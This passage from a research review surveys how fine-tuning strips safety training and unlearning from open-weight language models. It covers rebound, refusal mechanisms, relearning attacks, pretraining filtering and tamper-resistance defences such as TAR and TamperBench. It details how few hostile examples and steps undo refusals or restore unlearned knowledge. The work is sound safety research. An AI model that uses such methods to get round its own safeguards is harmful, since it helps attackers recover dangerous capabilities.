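A second experiment tested what the team call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Most of the loss came early, then the scores levelled off. The team found the same pattern when they trained models on positive film reviews and then on negative ones.

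The early drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The team compared copies of one small model after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and found the fastest initial decline in the 3-trillion-token copy. This is consistent with a pull towards pretraining, but not with the rates in the proof, where more pretraining data means a smaller change in the alignment score.

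A steep early drop can happen without any pull, because a model with thorough safety training gives unsafe answers a very low probability. Its loss on them is therefore high, and the first unsafe examples change its weights a lot. This does not explain why the models with the most safety training ended up the least safe. Hsiung and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning on harmless data, where a version of Llama 2 with 5,000 safety examples stayed safer than one with 1,000. More safety training may therefore lead to a less safe model only when the fine-tuning data is unsafe.

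### Recognising harm without refusing

On Guo and colleagues' routing account, harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact, but the last layers no longer turn it into a refusal. Part of their evidence concerns curvature, or how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights $b$ they computed

$$\hat F_b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th harmful request: it shows how each weight in the block affects the log probability of the right refusal. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, $\lambda$, measures curvature in the most sensitive direction. Near the safe model, a small change of size $\alpha$ in that direction shifts refusal behaviour by about $\tfrac12\lambda\alpha^2$, so doubling $\lambda$ doubles the effect of the same change.

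Extra safety training reduced this curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one block of the last layer, while it kept falling in the middle layers. When the team repeated the procedure with science questions instead of refusals, curvature in the last layer rose only 1.2-fold. Refusal also depended on fewer directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

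These measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. Gradients are usually large when a model gives the refusal a low probability, so curvature tends to rise whenever refusals become less likely, whatever the reason. The 11.2-fold rise may largely reflect that the model had stopped refusing.

The team also decoded each layer's state as though it were the final layer's while the model processed harmful requests. At each layer they measured the refusal margin, which is the difference between the scores of the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliance word. In the damaged model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

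They then copied the state of one layer, at the point where the reply begins, from the safe model into the damaged one. If $m$ is the refusal margin, the effect of the transplant is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{safe}}-m_{\text{damaged}}}$$

Transplanting the last layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one closed 96.9% of the gap between their margins. For example, if the damaged model's margin were −4 and the safe model's were 6, the patched model would score 5.69. The reverse transplant made the safe model's margin negative.

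However, the last layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it should give a high figure no matter where in the network the damage began. The result shows that the difference between the models has reached the last layer by the time the reply starts, but not that it arises there.

Guo and colleagues also point out that starting responses with a fixed refusal phrase made their damaged models much safer without further training. They take this as a sign that the models kept their internal knowledge of harm. But the same method worked on Qi, Panda and colleagues' base models, which had no safety training. The result therefore shows that the models can continue a refusal, which doesn't require safety training.

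Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 billion to 32 billion weights, on only harmless data to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The team trained probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply, which belongs to the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn. For each reading they measured the separation between the two kinds of request:

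$$d'=\frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests}-\text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

They then divided the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original's. A value of 1 means the probe separates the requests as well as before.

At the end of the request, the value was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, the median was 0.87 in models that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those that had lost some. The value was lower in models whose compliance had risen more. Within a single model, the harmful requests it went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

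We would expect this pattern if models still recognise harmful requests but that recognition no longer leads to refusal. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause. Their test requests were also easy to tell apart, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. On requests from unfamiliar sources, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the reply. The difference between the two positions remains, but recognition is no longer fully intact.

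Their results also suggest that the damage occurs earlier in the network than Guo and colleagues claimed. The models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the damage does not always occur in the same layers. They also found that base models separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as safe models do.

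If base models can already recognise harm, safety training mainly has to connect that recognition to refusal. The connection may be narrow enough for a small dataset to disrupt. A damaged model may also keep part of this connection, which a base model has yet to learn.

### A few directions in the weights

Zhang, He and colleagues, who repaired models with a single example, looked for an explanation in the gradient of that example, meaning the direction in which it pushes the weights. They split the gradient of each table of weights into simple components and ordered them by strength, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$. The share held by the strongest $m$ components is

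$$\text{share}(m)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

The gradient was low-rank, meaning that a few directions accounted for most of it. The 20 strongest directions, out of a possible several thousand, accounted for 86% of the gradient in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen 2.5. The team could also repair damaged models without a training run by editing the weights along just 20 such directions.

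A low-rank gradient helps only if different refusals push the weights in similar directions. The team therefore compared the main directions of individual general refusals with those of their full set of 256 safety examples. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, three such refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94 across the four models. A single refusal seems to push the weights in much the same directions as the whole set, which would explain why adding more examples improved safety so little.

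Some of the concentration would appear with any short text, because the gradient from one text cannot have more components than the text has tokens. The published shares cover only safety examples, so they don't show how refusals compare with other text. Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions suggests that refusal is more concentrated than some other skills, but they used a different measure.

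Zhang, He and colleagues also prove a result about speed. Let $r$ be the effective number of directions in which the loss curves, $\ell$ the greatest curvature, $\mu$ a constant for how steep the loss stays until training is nearly finished, and $\varepsilon$ the remaining loss one will accept. The number of training steps $t$ then satisfies

$$t=O\!\left(r\cdot\frac{\ell}{\mu}\cdot\log\frac{L(\theta_1)-L^{*}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

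where $L(\theta_1)$ is the damaged model's loss and $L^{*}$ the lowest loss possible. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, which agrees with the team's finding that ten passes were enough whatever the model's size. But the theorem assumes that $r$ is small, and it describes how quickly a model learns the repair example itself. Why learning one refusal should restore thousands of others depends on the overlap measurements.

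The paper also states that the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of harmful training. If so, damage and repair move the model back and forth along roughly the same line, and a short move can be undone by an equally short one. This is the most direct explanation of why removal and restoration both need little data, but the paper reports no angle between the two sets of directions, so the claim needs measurement. It also doesn't explain why harmless data should push a model along that line.

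### Why a pull towards pretraining cannot explain repair

Shallow alignment, output routing and the low-rank gradient are compatible, because they describe where refusal is concentrated in the reply, the network and the weights respectively. Together they suggest that safety training adds a small connection between recognising harm and starting a refusal. Breaking or remaking this connection takes little data because the model has nothing new to learn. This assumes that the knowledge behind a refused answer is still in the weights, which may not hold after training meant to delete that knowledge.

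Elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to slip back towards its pretrained behaviour, naturally explains removal. A base model answers many harmful requests, so a safe model that slips back will answer more of them too. Elasticity does not easily explain why repair can take only ten examples, or even one. Repair makes a compliant model refuse, so if pretraining pulls models towards compliance, repair has to work against that pull and should need more data than removal.

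The best defence of elasticity is that the harmful dataset is also small. Training on 100 harmful examples moves a model away from its pretrained state, just as safety training does, so the model should return as readily. Ji and colleagues found some evidence for this in a test that reversed the order of training. They trained Qwen models on negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards, and still observed elasticity.

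The reply works for film reviews, because a base model writes both kinds of review and a pull towards the middle helps from either side. For refusal, Llama 2's base model gave harmful replies to about 69% of the test requests, and Zhang, He and colleagues' damaged chat model answered about 95% of the same requests, though with a different judge. A pull towards pretraining could account for a fall from 95% to 69%. Below 69% it should have worked against the repairs, but they brought the rate down to 16.4% or less.

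A defender of elasticity could argue, probably correctly, that pretraining text also contains refusals, so a refusing model is not far from what pretraining taught. The base models' response to a refusal opening supports this. But if pretraining makes both answers and refusals easy to bring out, elasticity no longer predicts which way a model will shift, and the theory becomes hard to distinguish from the switch explanation.

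Experiments that vary the pretraining data could test whether elasticity or a switch-like refusal mechanism is the better explanation. Researchers could pretrain small models on two versions of the same text, with harmful questions mostly answered in the first and mostly refused in the second. They would then give both models the same safety training and find the smallest dataset that removes the safety behaviour and the smallest that restores it. If elasticity is right, removal should take little data and restoration a lot in the first model, and the reverse in the second. If refusal works like a switch, both should take little data in both models.

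A less expensive experiment could show whether safety training leaves anything behind after it breaks. Researchers would train two copies of one base model on ordinary conversations, adding safety examples for only one. They would then train both on the same compliant answers until they were equally unsafe, and count how many example refusals each needed to become safe. If the copy with earlier safety training needed far fewer, part of the connection must have survived. If both needed the same number, repair would take few examples only because installing safety takes few in the first place, and the much larger counts for base models would reflect how researchers had trained them. The test would also have to count false refusals.

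## Unlearned knowledge and knowledge never learned

Unlearning aims to delete the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model's weights. If it succeeded, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject again, which should take far more data than turning off refusals. In most tests, however, about a hundred to a few hundred examples have restored the knowledge. Keeping it out of the pretraining data has worked much better, but only for some kinds of knowledge.

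Unlearning reverses the roles of the two sides. The defender removes something from the model, and the attacker pays to restore it. Let $K(\theta)$ be a model's score on a test of the knowledge, $\theta_u$ the unlearned model and $\theta_\varnothing$ a similar model that never had the knowledge. The attacker's costs of reaching a score of $k$ are

$$n_{\text{relearn}}(k)=\min_{D,\,r}\big\{|D| : K(T_r(\theta_u,D))\ge k\big\},\qquad n_{\text{learn}}(k)=\min_{D,\,r}\big\{|D| : K(T_r(\theta_\varnothing,D))\ge k\big\}$$

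If relearning takes far less data than learning, the unlearning hid the knowledge rather than deleting it. If relearning takes about as much data as learning, the attacker gains nothing from the model's earlier training.

### How unlearning works

The defender needs two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model on both at once:

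$$L=-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes less likely to produce the text in the forget set. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects everything else. Another method, representation misdirection (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity on text from the forget set and preserves it on other text. A third method trains the model on wrong answers.

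A low test score after unlearning shows only that the model no longer gives the right answers. Researchers check for hidden knowledge by training the model further and seeing whether the answers return. But if the new training data contains those answers, the model may be learning them again. A good relearning test therefore uses data from which nobody could work out the answers.

### Recovering facts with other facts

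Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion in terms of information. Take a question whose answer is hard to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Deletion is complete if

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

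where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means that someone who examined the unlearned weights could do no better than guess.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment. They collected facts where knowing some does not help anyone infer the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If the facts are independent, any large improvement on the 157 must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

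They measured the result with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods on all three sets of facts from pretraining, when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat, because the questions were multiple choice. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model recovers to 62%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. If guessing alone gives 25%, the unlearned model has regained 37 of the 45 points that reflect knowledge, or 82%.

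Stronger unlearning did not delete the facts. When the team applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back a high score on the historical years.

The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. The team taught the model randomly generated birthdays and then made it unlearn them. After retraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, but again high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have deleted most of the information. This is only one dataset, but it fits the evidence that refusals are easy to remove, since they too come from training late in a model's development. The result also means that testing unlearning on newly taught facts can make a method look better than it is.

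The retraining test can miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether loosely related text could restore specific details. In one experiment, they made Llama 2 7B unlearn material about the Harry Potter novels, then retrained it on parts of that material with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The model began to produce the missing name again. In a similar experiment with invented authors, another model recovered book titles that did not appear in the retraining text.

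In both experiments, the model produced the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. With the invented authors, the success rate fell after 40 steps of retraining.

The team also tested hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking with 70 questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. One unlearned model averaged 1.27. After further training on harmless public text that did not contain the answers, it averaged 6.2, close to its level before unlearning.

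A small experiment with lists of first names suggests why this happens. The team trained a model to memorise lists in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn them. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and counted how often it then produced the pair. After 17 steps, the model did so every time if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, 97% of the time if it had appeared five times, 23% if three times and never if only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them, so training on one name brought back the other.

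*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless text can bring back unlearned knowledge more because its sentence structure resembles the forget set's than because the two share a topic, which plays only a limited part. The paper attributes the model's vulnerability to the forget set's repetitive structure. In the study's experiments, breaking up that structure suppressed relearning from harmless text and made unlearning faster and less damaging to the model's other abilities.

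How much knowledge seems to return also depends on the test. When Hu and colleagues retrained a model that had undergone RMU unlearning, it could answer multiple-choice questions on the subject again but could not complete sentences about it. Deeb and Roger's figures come from multiple-choice questions, so their models might show less recovered knowledge in written answers.

### How few examples relearning takes

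Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each method used 1,600 passages of biology text as the forget set and up to 1,600 ordinary passages as the retain set. The team saved eight copies per method at different stages and added one published model, for 65 in all. They then tried eleven ways of recovering the unlearned knowledge. Some altered the model, and others changed only the prompt.

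The table shows the best copy from five of the methods. Accuracy is on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After the most effective alteration | MMLU | Written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
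| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| PullBack and proJect | 31% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

To rank the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues used a score that subtracts lost utility from lost knowledge:

$$S=\frac{\big[K(\theta_0)-K(\theta_u)\big]-\big[U(\theta_0)-U(\theta_u)\big]}{K(\theta_0)-K_{\text{guess}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model can only guess on the subject but has lost no other ability. Representation rerouting, which redirects the model's internal activity on harmful text, scored highest, at 0.96. The model's accuracy on the subject fell by 44 points out of a possible 45, while its utility, a weighted average of three tests, fell by one point. After an attack, however, the model regained 40 of the 44 points. A nearly perfect score before an attack is therefore a poor predictor of the model's accuracy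 after one.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, yet they raised accuracy by more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only tamper attack resistance withstood the attacks, but it had left the model barely able to write fluently, so its low score afterwards is not very reassuring.

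The defender therefore used at least 12.5 times as many passages to hide the knowledge as the attacker used to recover it. Neither passage count is the minimum needed.

### Relearning compared with removing refusals

Relearning in these experiments took about as many examples and steps as removing refusals did. The first two rows of the table come from the 2023 and 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat, and the other rows come from experiments on models based on Llama 3 8B.

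| What the training undid | Examples | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 | 5 | Most harmful grade rose from 0.3% to 50.0% of responses |
| Refusals | 100 | 6 | Attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% |
| Unlearned biology, Che and colleagues | 64 | 1 | Accuracy up by more than 25 points for six of eight methods |
| Unlearned biology, Che and colleagues | 128 or fewer | 16 or fewer | Accuracy up by more than 30 points for all methods that kept the model useful |
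| Unlearned facts, Deeb and Roger | 628 | Not comparable | At least 88% of the original's accuracy |

A small gap between these counts means little, because a passage from a scientific paper may be much longer than a request and its answer. The outcomes also differ, since a model can answer a harmful request without getting the facts right.

Some of the regained accuracy may reflect better test-taking. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model could score well above 25% without recovering any biology knowledge. But such test-taking cannot fully explain scores between 57% and 71%, and Hu and colleagues saw knowledge return in written answers too.

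An attacker who wants help with an openly dangerous request may need to undo both refusal training and unlearning. The examples needed for each would still total only a few hundred, and one dataset might do both jobs. The unlearning methods in these tests would add little to the data an attacker needs if used as a second barrier.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

At least in small models, unlearning can fail even when the training is strong enough to make a model behave as though it had never known the subject. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, intending to remove its Korean, and trained a second model on the English text alone for comparison.

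The team then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only one, on Korean text as well as English. No unlearning method could do better if judged only by behaviour. Yet when they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's weights had kept knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed, and training a new model on those outputs did not transfer it.

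In practice, a developer has no model that never learned the subject, because making one is the difficulty. The team therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and trained a fresh model, the student, to match it. The student relearned Korean, or multiplication and division in a parallel experiment, much more slowly than its teacher. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Students of poor teachers resisted relearning less well. In the arithmetic experiment, this happened with the teacher produced by RMU, which solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was supposed to keep, against 80% for the teacher produced by the best method.

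Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old weights only partly before the distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ is its strength. The student starts from the unlearned model when $\alpha$ is 0, and from random weights when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. As $\alpha$ rises, less of the old knowledge remains, but the student needs more training to recover its useful abilities.

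To measure what this bought, Lee, Foote and colleagues placed each student on a scale between the unlearned model and the filtered one. Let $P$ be a model's score on the removed skill after relearning. Then

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{student}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

If the unlearned model recovers to 80%, the filtered model reaches only 20% and the student reaches 35%, the student's robustness is 0.75. For language, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used. The strongest setting matched the filtered model using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

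For a model that cost 10 million dollars to pretrain, the defender would therefore pay roughly 6 to 8 million. Developers often distil a model to make a cheaper version. For a company that already planned to do this, the extra cost is much smaller because it only has to add the unlearning first.

The attacker can no longer recover a whole subject from a handful of examples, and the training needed rises towards what it would take to teach the subject to a model that never knew it. The experiments followed relearning for 500 steps, whereas Che and colleagues' attacks used 16 or fewer. But Casper and colleagues' estimate that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars also applies here.

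The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Partial damage and distillation slowed the return of biology and hacking knowledge but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that they trained too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A developer with more compute might do better, but the experiment does not show by how much.

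### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can avoid this problem by removing the dangerous material before pretraining begins. The released model is then $\theta_\varnothing$ itself. Lee, Foote and colleagues considered filtering impractical at full scale because it requires checking all the pretraining data. Two months later, O'Brien and colleagues showed that this checking can take little compute.

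They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, aiming to leave out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter first searched each document for a list of specialist terms. More than 90% of documents passed this stage, and a small language model trained to recognise the subject checked the rest. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model, and the full run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

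The filtering took little compute but was imprecise. Both filtered models were pretrained without any of the documents that the word search had flagged, which made up 8.42% of the total and included many harmless ones. General test scores did not fall, but a developer of a medical or scientific model might object to losing so much biology. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters.

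O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing knowledge to the filtered models with about 24,000 scientific documents. The models substantially resisted this training for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best existing post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of unlearning used for comparison.

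The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about 136 dollars at an assumed price of 4 dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands, but they argue that the main obstacle would be data. The harmless stand-in data they used came from a project that cost more than 200,000 dollars, including its tests, so they estimate that a suitable training set might cost tens of thousands. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble, because the attacker would need experts to write or select it.

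The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the data has to be. Their 10,000 steps are also not a lower bound on the training needed to learn the subject. The models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and a stronger model might need fewer steps.

### Information in the prompt, and tendencies

Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights but does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and included in each prompt a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

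An attacker with the right passage could read it without a model's help, as the team notes, so the model may add little. The gap matters more for models that search the web and combine what they find, because the user does not need to know which passage to look for.

Filtering has also failed in at least one prominent case, OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues. They suggest that success may depend on how a developer carries out the filtering. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it, so outsiders cannot easily tell why a filter worked or failed.

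Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing that filtering works for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered to remove harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. Other teams had found filtered models easier to trick with some kinds of prompt.

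O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. But a model can learn a tendency to comply from almost any text in which someone answers a question. If this is right, filtering can only limit what information a model can give after it stops refusing. It cannot replace refusal training or make refusals harder to remove.

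### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is hard to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, and a good programmer can work out a lot of it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried a related approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

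The loss from the cuts was small compared with the gain from the rest of the training. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57.2 points, and the cuts took away 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, on a test of coding agents. Much of its hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

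K3.1 Pro is not a clean test of pretraining filtering. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes it as a post-trained version of K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also says that the two models differ mainly in their later training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was therefore probably still in the weights when the new training began. Evidence from unlearning suggests that it takes little data to bring out such knowledge.

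The two scores do not show how much training would close the 9.5-point gap. To find out, a tester would have to train the released model further until it matched the uncut version, and count the training examples needed. An attacker may have little reason to close the gap, since the released model already solves four in five of the tasks.

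## Whether training can raise the cost of removal

Developers can try to train a model so that its safety behaviour is harder to remove. Some of these defences withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning in their designers' tests, but in outside tests even the best lasted only several hundred steps. Models trained with the longest-lasting defences tend to lose much of their ordinary ability. Defences work better against brief or accidental damage than against a determined attacker.

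### Safety as a curve

Tamper resistance can be plotted as a model's remaining safety against the amount of further training. For an ordinary safe model, the curve starts high and drops almost at once. A defence should keep the curve high for longer, or ruin the model's abilities by the time it falls. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) point out that testing a model only before and after an attack misses the shape of the curve. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe.

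Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, reduce the curve to the number of steps an attacker needs:

$$\tau(\theta)=\inf_{r\in R}\;\inf\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)]\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on the answers the attacker wants, $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ steps, and $R$ is a stated family of attacks. An attack succeeds when the loss falls to $\varepsilon$. The formula takes the fastest attack in $R$, so one fast attack makes $\tau$ small even if all the others fail.

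Resisting further training is different from resisting jailbreak prompts. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with extra protection against jailbreaks. After hostile fine-tuning, it answered 84.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Conversely, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models trained to withstand fine-tuning failed against simple attacks of other kinds.

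### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. In each round, the procedure fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. The aim is to find weights from which an attacker cannot easily reach an unsafe model:

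$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is large when the attacked copy is unsafe. The second is large when the original model gets worse at ordinary text or its internal activity on such text changes. The two constants set the balance between the terms. It would be difficult to work out exactly how each weight affects the copy 64 steps later, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and updates the original with whatever change would improve the copy.

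The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Training to make the attacker's loss as high as possible taught the model to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token disrupted the whole simulated attack.

TAR worked best for unlearned knowledge. The table shows biology results averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks. The general score is for MMLU, excluding the related subjects.

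| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General score | Biology before attacks | Biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU unlearning | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR protected refusals much less well. After hostile fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's score for written conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

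Other defences work differently but have a similar weakness. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen of them. Most try to stop a model from learning harmful answers. The rest let it learn them but are designed to wreck its general abilities in the process. All fifteen are built for a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for only a few steps, but a real attacker isn't bound by those limits once the model is released.

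### The price in ability

Across biology, chemistry and hacking, TAR lowered the general score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. An outside retest in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found far greater losses on other tasks in a published TAR model that had unlearned dangerous biology. The model's MMLU score had fallen from 65.7% to 55.0%, its school mathematics score from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its programming score from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often replied with nonsense, even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

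The defence had also weakened the model's ordinary refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 4.3% to 18.8% before any attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that TAR training may have eroded the earlier refusal training, much as other fine-tuning does.

Dahlgren and Muhamed combine safety and ability in one number, the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt$$

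Safety is the share of dangerous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The two are multiplied, so a model scores well only if it keeps both high at the same time. TAR came last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its safety stayed high throughout the 500-step attack, but it had little capability left.

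A version of Llama 3 trained with another defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, which is close to the undefended Llama 3.1's 0.316, especially as each test had only 100 questions. The integral is a doubtful measure of resistance, though. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored highest, at 0.358, with none of the three defences in the comparison. A model can score well if it has little biology knowledge to begin with and changes little during the attack.

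### TamperBench

The broadest comparison is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with published defences. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two imitated a developer who fine-tunes on harmless data, and seven were deliberate attacks. For each model and method, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its starting score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

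Harmfulness was the average grade for responses to harmful requests, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full, specific and convincing answer. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

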